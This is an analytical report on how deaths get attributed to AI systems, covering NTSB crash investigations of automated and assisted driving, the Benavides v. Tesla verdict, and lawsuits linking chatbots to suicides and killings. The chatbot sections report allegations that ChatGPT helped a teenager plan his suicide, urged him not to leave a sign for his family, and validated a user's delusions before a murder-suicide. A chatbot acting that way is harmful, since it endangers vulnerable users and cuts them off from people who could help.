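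The fullest example of a crash investigation involving an AI system is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), on the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators checked the logs of Uber's software against Volvo's built-in recorders. They studied video of the road and the operator, and records from the services that streamed video to the operator's phone. They visited the site at the same time of night to check the street lighting, and used police measurements of how hard the car could brake there. They confirmed that the operator was licensed and trained, found no sign of fatigue, and ruled out a mechanical fault in the car.

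Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were formal parties to the investigation. This gives the board access to data that only the companies hold, but each party has an interest in the outcome.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The Volvo was driving itself at about 44 mph on a route that Uber had mapped. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

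| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
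| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; software registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
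| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away and the system logged no faults, but the software failed to predict where she would go. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It could predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

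Uber had also limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, although the car could brake at about 9 on that road. If avoiding a collision required more than the limit, the software waited one second to check for a false alarm and let the operator act, but it did not warn the operator that it was waiting. It then braked up to the limit only if this could still prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, Uber had designed it to sound an alert and slow down gently rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

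The Volvo's own emergency braking could have done that, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

Vasquez was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log recorded no interaction. Phone records showed that her personal phone was streaming a television program. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said that this phone was on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another phone.

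She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency," in which people become worse at watching for a system's failures as the system becomes more reliable.

Several changes could have saved Herzberg. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own braking switched on, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had a reputation to protect, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided it or slowed down a lot. Uber told the board that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before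 impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. That is weaker evidence, since Uber revised the software knowing how the original had failed.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely watched the footage from the cameras that faced operators. The board also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

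That statement does not mention the software's failure to recognise Herzberg. The board analysed the failure at length, but reasoned that errors are normal in a system under development and that safety therefore depends on the safeguards around the system. Halpern says every causal model contains this kind of judgement about what is normal. The judgement also affects counts of deaths, because a tally based on statements of probable cause would attribute this one to human error. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, agreed with the report but wrote separately that "automation played a significant part".

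Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. There, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, in a one-page letter that gives no reasons, and sent the case back. Local prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday reports that the prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer blamed Uber for putting her in the car without a second employee.

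Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Meyer (2019), so no court ever compared the company's role with the operator's. Because a criminal court judges only the people prosecutors charge, the conviction is evidence about Vasquez's conduct but not evidence that Uber contributed less.

### Two Ford crashes, eight days apart

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) deals with cars that Ford sold to the public, unlike the Tempe car, which was a prototype with a paid operator. Both Fords were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system that lets people take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. In San Antonio in February 2024, one hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, the other was travelling at 72 mph through a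 45 mph work zone when it hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford's driver nor the software braked or steered.

The probable cause of the San Antonio crash was distraction, probably by the navigation screen. In Philadelphia it was alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, along with distraction, probably by a phone. The board traced the distraction in both crashes to overreliance on BlueCruise.

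Ford told investigators that it did not expect current cameras and radar to identify a stationary car with enough confidence to trigger braking in such conditions. Above 65 mph, its cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles, because the software might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake suddenly in traffic. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, a Ford spokesperson pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures". BlueCruise may still have contributed to the deaths through its design.

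Investigators found one such design weakness by experiment. BlueCruise uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, and warns them after five continuous seconds of looking away. A brief glance at the road resets the timer. When a test driver held up a phone in line with the road and looked at it, the system recorded him as looking through the windshield. The Philadelphia driver could therefore have used her phone without getting a warning.

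The board's lists of contributing factors differ between the two crashes. The San Antonio list included the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car. The Philadelphia list left this out and instead included the driver's speed and Ford's poor integration of a function that can keep the car near the speed limit. Yet the board thought both situations were probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as the Philadelphia driver's much greater speeding, but a factor left off the list can still have made a difference to the crash.

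Moments before each collision, a car ahead of the Ford swerved around the same obstacle. This suggests that an attentive driver could avoid it, though not easily, because the driver who swerved in Philadelphia lost control and hit the barriers. As in Tempe, prosecutors in the Philadelphia case charged the person at the wheel. The charge was homicide while driving under the influence, according to Audacy.

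Reconstruction also depends on what the manufacturer chose to record. Ford's cars kept no record of whether the speed-limiting function was on. In Philadelphia, investigators could infer that it was off, because it allows at most 20 mph above the speed limit and the car was going faster. In San Antonio, they could not tell. NTSB (2026) noted that no federal rule requires these systems to record crash data.

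### Dividing the injuries in the Cruise crash

Injuries from a single crash can also have different causes. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan struck a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi pulled over when it should have stayed still.

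Each stage has a different counterfactual. The software contributed nothing to the first impact. Whether it contributed to the second depends on how quickly one thinks a car should have reacted to a person thrown in front of it, and a good human driver might have hit her too. The software's role in the dragging is much clearer, because she would have had none of the injuries from it if the robotaxi had stayed where it was.

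The Nissan driver is still a cause of the later injuries, because without the first impact the woman would never have been under the robotaxi. The driver's conduct therefore meets the but-for test for all three stages, and the software's meets it for at least the last. Doctors may be able to separate a fracture caused by the first impact from skin damage caused by dragging. If she had died, attribution would have been harder, because investigators would have needed to know whether she would have survived the two impacts without the dragging.

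They would also have needed the full video. Cruise's first report to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted filing a false report. Anyone relying on that report would have attributed far too much of the harm to the Nissan.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned percentages of responsibility to a driver and a manufacturer. The case concerned the Autopilot crash described in the first section, which killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. The driver, George McGee, was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

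The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways, which have no junctions, but deliberately let drivers use it elsewhere (Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict*). They also accused the company of misrepresenting what Autopilot could do. Tesla maintained that McGee was solely at fault, because he was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

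Even so, Autopilot contributed if a version that refused to run on that road would have prevented the crash. That is uncertain, because McGee might still have reached for the phone on the floor, as people also do in cars without driver assistance. The plaintiffs' argument about the design had some support from the NTSB, which in 2017 had asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to prevent such systems from working in conditions they were not designed for. Ford later restricted hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways, and the board praised the restriction.

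Jurors found a defect that was a "legal cause of damage" (Cases of Note, 2025). They assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). They set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owes 33%, or about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

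Tesla asked the trial court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it would "chill innovation" and harm road safety (Fortune (2025)). Judge Beth Bloom refused, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*, and the company appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla.

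Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That reason is weak on its own, because a company can behave recklessly even if someone else behaved worse. The judge also told jurors to consider Tesla's knowledge of the danger and the degree of its misconduct, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Whether the evidence against Tesla was strong enough is a separate question for the appeal.

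The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage). Three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages is more than the jury awarded, so the limit would reduce the award only if the court counts Tesla's share alone. Punitive damages would then fall to about $128 million. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to restrict manufacturers' liability for such systems died in committee in March, though its sponsor can file it again.

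### A jury's percentages and an investigator's list

The Benavides jury applied comparative fault, under which jurors weigh how badly each party behaved and divide responsibility into shares that total 100%. Because Tesla owes only its own share, each percentage point of fault assigned to it added $1.29 million to what it owed, before punitive damages.

NTSB investigators can name as many factors as they find without weighting them, because they don't have to assign shares that add up to 100 percent. They can also name parties nobody has sued, as they did with Arizona's transport department. Jurors usually divide fault only among the parties on the verdict form. If the form also listed the authority that designed the junction, the other parties' shares might fall even though their conduct was the same. The Shapley shares in the sepsis example fell for the same reason.

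The 33% is therefore a share of fault, not a measurement of how much Autopilot contributed to the death or the probability that it was a cause. Before dividing fault, the jurors had to decide that the defect was a legal cause. If they were right that a safer design would have prevented the crash, Autopilot's design was fully a but-for cause, and so was McGee's decision to reach for the phone. Recording a third of a death in a tally of contributions would confuse fault with contribution.

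People can just as easily read too much into a finding that a driver overrode the software. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Texas crash in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. This explains why Autopilot did not control the speed, but not why the driver pressed the pedal. The log would look much the same whether the driver mistook the accelerator for the brake, expected the car to stop itself or wanted to go faster.

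### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

Supporters of automated driving often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. Officials make looser versions of the claim. Landsberg put driver error at more than 90% in the Tempe report, and the NTSB testified to the US Senate that the large majority of road deaths "can be directly linked to human error".

The 94% comes from a two-page note that Santokh Singh wrote for the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in 2015. It uses a survey in which researchers investigated 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, they identified the event that made it unavoidable, such as a car drifting into another lane, and chose a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for that event. After weighting the sample to represent the whole country, Singh assigned the critical reason to drivers in 94% of crashes, to vehicles in 2% and to the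 road or weather in 2%, with the remaining 2% unknown.

Singh warned that the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain, and that readers should not interpret it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. Suppose a driver brakes too late for a sharp bend that has no warning sign, in a car with worn tyres. A coder could accurately record late braking, but the statistic would omit the missing sign and the worn tyres, though fixing either might also have prevented the crash. In Tempe the last failure was probably Vasquez's glance at her phone, and a coder who chose it would have had nowhere to enter the missing second operator or the disabled brakes.

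The percentages add up to 100 only because the survey allowed one critical reason per crash, so better cars and roads might still prevent more than 4% of crashes. Similarly, linking a quarter of breast cancers to known risk factors does not mean that the other three quarters have no known cause.

The survey also doesn't show that automated driving would prevent 94% of crashes, because a computer that replaces a driver can make mistakes of its own, as Uber's did. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reanalysed the survey in 2020. They estimated that automated cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if their only advantages were better perception and freedom from drowsiness or drink. Many of the other crashes involved choices such as driving too fast for the conditions, which automated cars would avoid only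 if their designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

### Mechanism and frequency

Investigating individual crashes is a very good way to find out how they happened. Nobody could have learned from a crash rate that Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Once investigators had found this flaw, Uber could fix it by making the software keep an object's earlier positions. The company also allowed the software to brake to soften an impact it couldn't prevent, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and put a second operator back in the car.

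Crash investigations cannot show how often a particular cause leads to crashes. In every crash involving driver assistance that the NTSB had investigated before the two Ford cases, the probable cause included inattention or distraction stemming from overreliance on the system. This is good evidence that overreliance can kill. But the board investigates only a small selection of crashes, and there is no crash to investigate when a car brakes in time. The pattern therefore doesn't show what share of drivers rely too much on these systems, or whether they crash more often than people who drive without them.

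Dividing deaths by mileage does not help if the miles were chosen because of the crash. Uber's test cars had completed the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. One death in that distance is a rate more than 100 times the US average of about one per 100 million miles. But the only reason to single out that loop is that Herzberg died there, and the same calculation for any of Uber's other routes would give a rate of zero.

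## Deaths after conversations with chatbots: lawsuits, case histories and base rates

When someone dies by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, investigators may have a complete transcript, but they still have to infer whether the person would have acted differently if the chatbot had responded differently. They can base that inference only on the transcript and on what else was happening in the person's life. After a car crash, by contrast, investigators can replay the recorded data and test whether different software would have braked in time.

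### What a case history contains

Chat logs establish that a chatbot was involved, and sometimes they also show that it supplied information the user lacked, or that the user was about to ask for help and dropped the idea after reading a reply. How often a word or theme appears is weaker evidence. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, counts 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. The family alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, but Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. Unlike a word count, the order of the messages could help to show whether Mathias or ChatGPT was leading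 the conversations.

Earlier mental illness is hard to interpret because it raises the chance that the person would have died anyway, but may also make them more susceptible to what a chatbot tells them. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). He survived, so lawyers can ask him what he would have done without ChatGPT, though he has a stake in the answer and may not know.

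Investigators also look for other stresses, such as a break-up or trouble at school, and ask whether the person had access to means of suicide. Access matters a great deal because many suicidal crises are short, and people who get through one often do not die by suicide later. So a chatbot's reply could affect whether someone survives, by delaying an attempt even a single night or by removing a reason to wait.

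### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personas, and had become attached to one based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Tech Justice Law, a legal nonprofit that represents her, describes his death as the "predictable result" of the defendants' conduct after months of manipulation by the app's characters.

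This claim is about the app's whole design more than any one reply. Garcia argues that the company made the chatbots seem human, exploited users psychologically and marketed the app to children. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The relevant counterfactual is therefore an app that lacked those features or that children could not use.

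Sewell had seen a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and his parents had taken away his phone a few days before his death because of trouble at school. Garcia attributes his decline to the app, but he could also have spent more time on it because his mental health was already getting worse. Heavy use before his death fits both explanations, so school reports and medical notes from before he joined would be better evidence than the logs. They could show whether the decline had already begun.

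Character Technologies defended itself mainly on free speech grounds. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, quotes the company's claim that courts have consistently used the First Amendment to dismiss such suits, including ones over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. If that argument had succeeded, the company would have escaped liability even if its chatbot had contributed to the death.

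In May 2025 the judge let most of the case continue. She was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by FIRE, a free-speech group that calls her analysis cursory. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that she also accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about defects in its design. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this might give plaintiffs "false hope". At this early stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that the app contributed to Sewell's death.

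The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so a settlement does not establish causation.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They make a more specific causal claim than Garcia, alleging that ChatGPT gave Adam practical help with his suicide, offered to help write a note and drew him away from people who might have stopped him. In their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, they quote an exchange in which Adam wrote of leaving a sign for someone in his family to notice, and ChatGPT urged him not to.

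The parents also argue that OpenAI could have made a safer version. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports their allegation that the company already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. They say OpenAI's own monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If so, OpenAI had a way to detect the danger, and the relevant comparison is with a chatbot that would have ended the conversation or brought in a human.

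OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It gave several reasons:

- Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.
- ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to trusted people or crisis services. (In the United States, anyone can call or text 988.)
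- He had written that he had reached out to people around him and that they had ignored him (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).
- He had misused the platform, and this misuse caused his actions, as Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, summarises the argument.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but they fall well short of showing that he would have, because most people who have such thoughts never die by suicide. The referrals show that many of ChatGPT's replies were appropriate, but other replies could still have done harm. If people around Adam ignored him, that may also have contributed to his death, but it doesn't reduce ChatGPT's contribution. The argument that he misused ChatGPT is mostly about fault rather than cause.

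The parents' evidence also varies in strength. Adam could probably have found practical information elsewhere, so its presence in the log is only moderate evidence that ChatGPT made a difference. The reply about his family is much stronger evidence, because it discouraged him from something he was considering that might have led to a rescue.

### One chat history and two deaths

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He believed she was spying on him, and ChatGPT allegedly validated that belief. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and the executor of his mother's estate sued in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

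OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to halt or dismiss Soelberg's case because it was so similar to the state case. Courthouse News reports that Seeborg refused in April 2026 because the state case might leave questions open. The state court could decide what caused the killing without deciding what caused the suicide.

Anyone counting deaths linked to chatbots should assess Soelberg's death and his mother's separately, even though they share one chat history. If ChatGPT's replies strengthened his delusion, they may have contributed directly to her death. He may then have killed himself because of what he had done, in which case ChatGPT would have contributed to his death only through hers. Or he might have died by suicide that month regardless.

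### Suicide as an intervening act

Common-law courts long treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation, so a person whose carelessness drove someone to suicide was usually not liable for the death. The two main exceptions were hospitals and jails, which could be liable because they had taken charge of the victim, and defendants who had caused a mental state in which the victim could not control the impulse. Many courts now simply ask whether the suicide was foreseeable.

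California, where most of the ChatGPT suits are, has precedents that could help either side. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeal court held that someone who deliberately causes serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide, but kept the uncontrollable-impulse requirement for negligence claims. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent suicide. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot is at most such a counsellor. The families can answer that the plaintiffs in *Nally* accused the church of doing too little, whereas their own claim is that ChatGPT made things worse.

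Courts first consider causation in fact. In California, they ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, a test that Massachusetts has largely abandoned. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) is the leading case. California's test normally includes the but-for test, so a family still has to show that the person would probably have lived without the defendant's conduct.

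Foreseeability looks easier for the families to prove, because OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. It is harder for a jury to decide whether the suicide was independent of the chatbot. It was independent if the person had already decided to die and the replies merely failed to dissuade them, but not if the person found a reason to die in the replies. Many people who are thinking about suicide are somewhere between these two cases and change their minds from hour to hour.

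The families also bring product liability claims, which require them to prove a defect and causation but not always carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside those rules. Focal News describes whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question in the San Francisco cases. The answer will affect who pays, but it won't show whether ChatGPT contributed to any death.

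### Tumbler Ridge and the failure to warn

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, then died by suicide. OpenAI's safety team had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence, but the company had not told the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which retells a Guardian report, British Columbia accuses OpenAI's leaders of overruling staff who wanted to call the police. OpenAI has said it banned the account but saw no imminent threat that met its threshold for a police referral.

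Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

A phone call to the police would have prevented the attack only if they had taken the warning seriously, found legal grounds to act and done something that still prevented an attack eight months later. If each step had an 80% chance given the one before, the call would have had a 51% chance of preventing the attack (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), barely more likely than not. At 70% a step, the chance falls to 34%. These percentages are invented, and the real ones depend partly on what the shooter wrote. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has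 refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

The plaintiffs must also establish that OpenAI had a duty to warn. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court imposed a duty on therapists to protect people whom a patient threatens, and courts would have to extend a similar duty to a software company. In another case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the shooter planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiff there also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, a separate claim that needs different evidence.

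A company can be at fault for failing to warn of a danger that its software revealed, even if the software did not contribute to the harm. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had no warning to pass on, and the Tumbler Ridge attack might still have happened. The deaths should be counted as ones to which AI contributed only if ChatGPT's replies helped the shooter plan the attack or decide to carry it out.

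### Where the lawsuits stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a death. The rulings so far concern whether and where cases can proceed.

| Case | Main causal claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | The design of Character.AI led to a boy's suicide | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; settlement announced in January 2026 |
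| *Raine* | ChatGPT helped a boy to die and kept him from getting help | OpenAI denies causation; no reported verdict |
| Coordinated San Francisco suits | ChatGPT's design caused suicides and other psychological harm | 33 suits before one judge; no reported verdict |
| Soelberg's estate | ChatGPT fed the delusions that led to a killing and a suicide | Judge refused in April 2026 to halt or dismiss the case as a duplicate |
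| Florida State University | ChatGPT encouraged a shooting, and OpenAI gave no warning | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss |
| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI could have prevented a shooting by warning police | Allegations only |

The number of suits is growing quickly. A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 in January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026), and by December there were 33. In one week in October, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Thirty new plaintiffs brought the Tumbler Ridge litigation to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*).

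Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In the United States, bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, so courts may never test some of the claims about Character.AI's app.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of deaths. The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes seven suits filed together in November 2025, four concerning people who died and three concerning living users. One shooting has led to dozens of claims. Most bereaved families never sue, and many would not think to look for a chat log.

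Some deaths are attributed to a chatbot's medical advice. The parents of Bowen Wan, the woman with epilepsy described in the first section, say ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she stopped her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Doctors know a lot about what happens when people stop taking anti-seizure drugs, so it is much easier to establish whether she would have lived if she had kept taking hers than to establish anything about a suicidal person's state of mind. The court would still have to decide whether she would have stopped without the schedule.

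### Ninety thousand deaths with no effect at all

The case histories come from an enormous population of users. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. Suppose chatbots have a billion weekly users who die by suicide at that rate:

1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000 deaths a year

That is about 1,700 a week, assuming that chatbots have no effect on anyone. Users differ from the world population in age, sex and country, so their true base rate could be somewhat different. At 7 per 100,000, the annual total would be 70,000, and at 12 it would be 120,000.

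If chatbots raised or lowered the risk by 1%, they would add or prevent 900 deaths a year. Either effect would matter a great deal, but nobody could detect it by reviewing cases, because nothing would distinguish the 900 additional deaths from the other 90,000.

An alarming chat log is not enough to show that a chatbot contributed to a death, because suicidal people talk about suicide and some of them will do so with a chatbot. If one in ten of the people who died had discussed suicide with a chatbot (an invented figure), there would be 9,000 such logs a year even if no reply had influenced anyone. A reviewer might find clear evidence in a few of them, like the exchange about Adam Raine's family. But most would show a distressed person receiving some sensible replies and some poor ones before dying. The logs would also exclude people whom a chatbot had talked out of suicide.

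The 1% is also a net effect, so chatbots could be contributing to 5,900 suicides a year while preventing 5,000. Chatbots could even prevent more suicides than they contribute to, and every one of the lawsuits could still be justified.

National statistics are little help in detecting an effect this small. US suicides fell by about 3% in 2020 and rose by nearly 5% in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. To find a 1% effect in such figures, researchers would first have to explain much larger changes that had nothing to do with chatbots.

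### What OpenAI's prevalence figures measure

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so this was roughly 1.2 million people.

OpenAI's estimate is based on what people write. Its software searches for conversations that fit the company's definitions, so it misses people who keep their plans to themselves and may include some who are not in danger. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can alter the result a lot. The weekly figures can't be added up to get a yearly number of people, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

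The figure does not measure deaths. Among a billion users, about 1,700 suicides would be expected each week. Even if all of those people had been among the 1.5 million who had such conversations that week, there would have been almost 900 people with such conversations for each death.

The estimate shows how many people a good or bad reply from ChatGPT might affect, and that number is large enough for small changes in the replies to matter. It doesn't measure harm from ChatGPT, because any product this popular would have many users who have considered or planned suicide. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, and more than 1% say they made a plan.

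### Studies that could measure the effect

In a psychological autopsy, researchers interview relatives and friends after a suicide and review medical and other records. They could also review chat logs and ask when the person's condition changed, what they used the chatbot for and who else knew. The method works well for piecing together a history that no single record contains. But hindsight can distort what relatives remember, for example after they have read a disturbing transcript. Without a comparison group, the method also cannot show how often people with similar conversations survive.

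A case-control study supplies that group. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users who died had long late-night conversations with a chatbot in their last month, compared with 100 of 1,000 living users of the same age and sex. The odds ratio, which approximates the relative risk when deaths are rare, is

(300 ÷ 700) ÷ (100 ÷ 900) ≈ 3.9

People in crisis sleep badly and may be awake at night looking for someone to talk to, so late-night chatbot use before a death does not by itself show that the chatbot contributed to it. A better comparison would include only people who had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and test whether those who died had received different replies from those who survived. Even then, the replies depend partly on what each person wrote, so researchers would need to compare conversations in which people had written very similar messages.

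In a cohort study, researchers follow users forward and link their usage logs to death registers. This avoids reliance on memory, and it can reveal lives saved as well as lives lost. It needs the companies' cooperation, strong privacy protection and a great many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a relative increase d in deaths, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each of two equal groups needs roughly this many expected deaths:

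7.84 × (2 + d) ÷ d²

Detecting a 20% increase would take about 430 deaths, or 4.8 million people in each group for a year. Detecting a 1% increase would take about 158,000 deaths, or 1.75 billion people in each group, which is more than the number of users. Larger effects are far easier to study in people at high risk. If users who have disclosed suicidal plans die at a rate of 500 per 100,000 a year (again an invented figure), 86,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a 20% difference.

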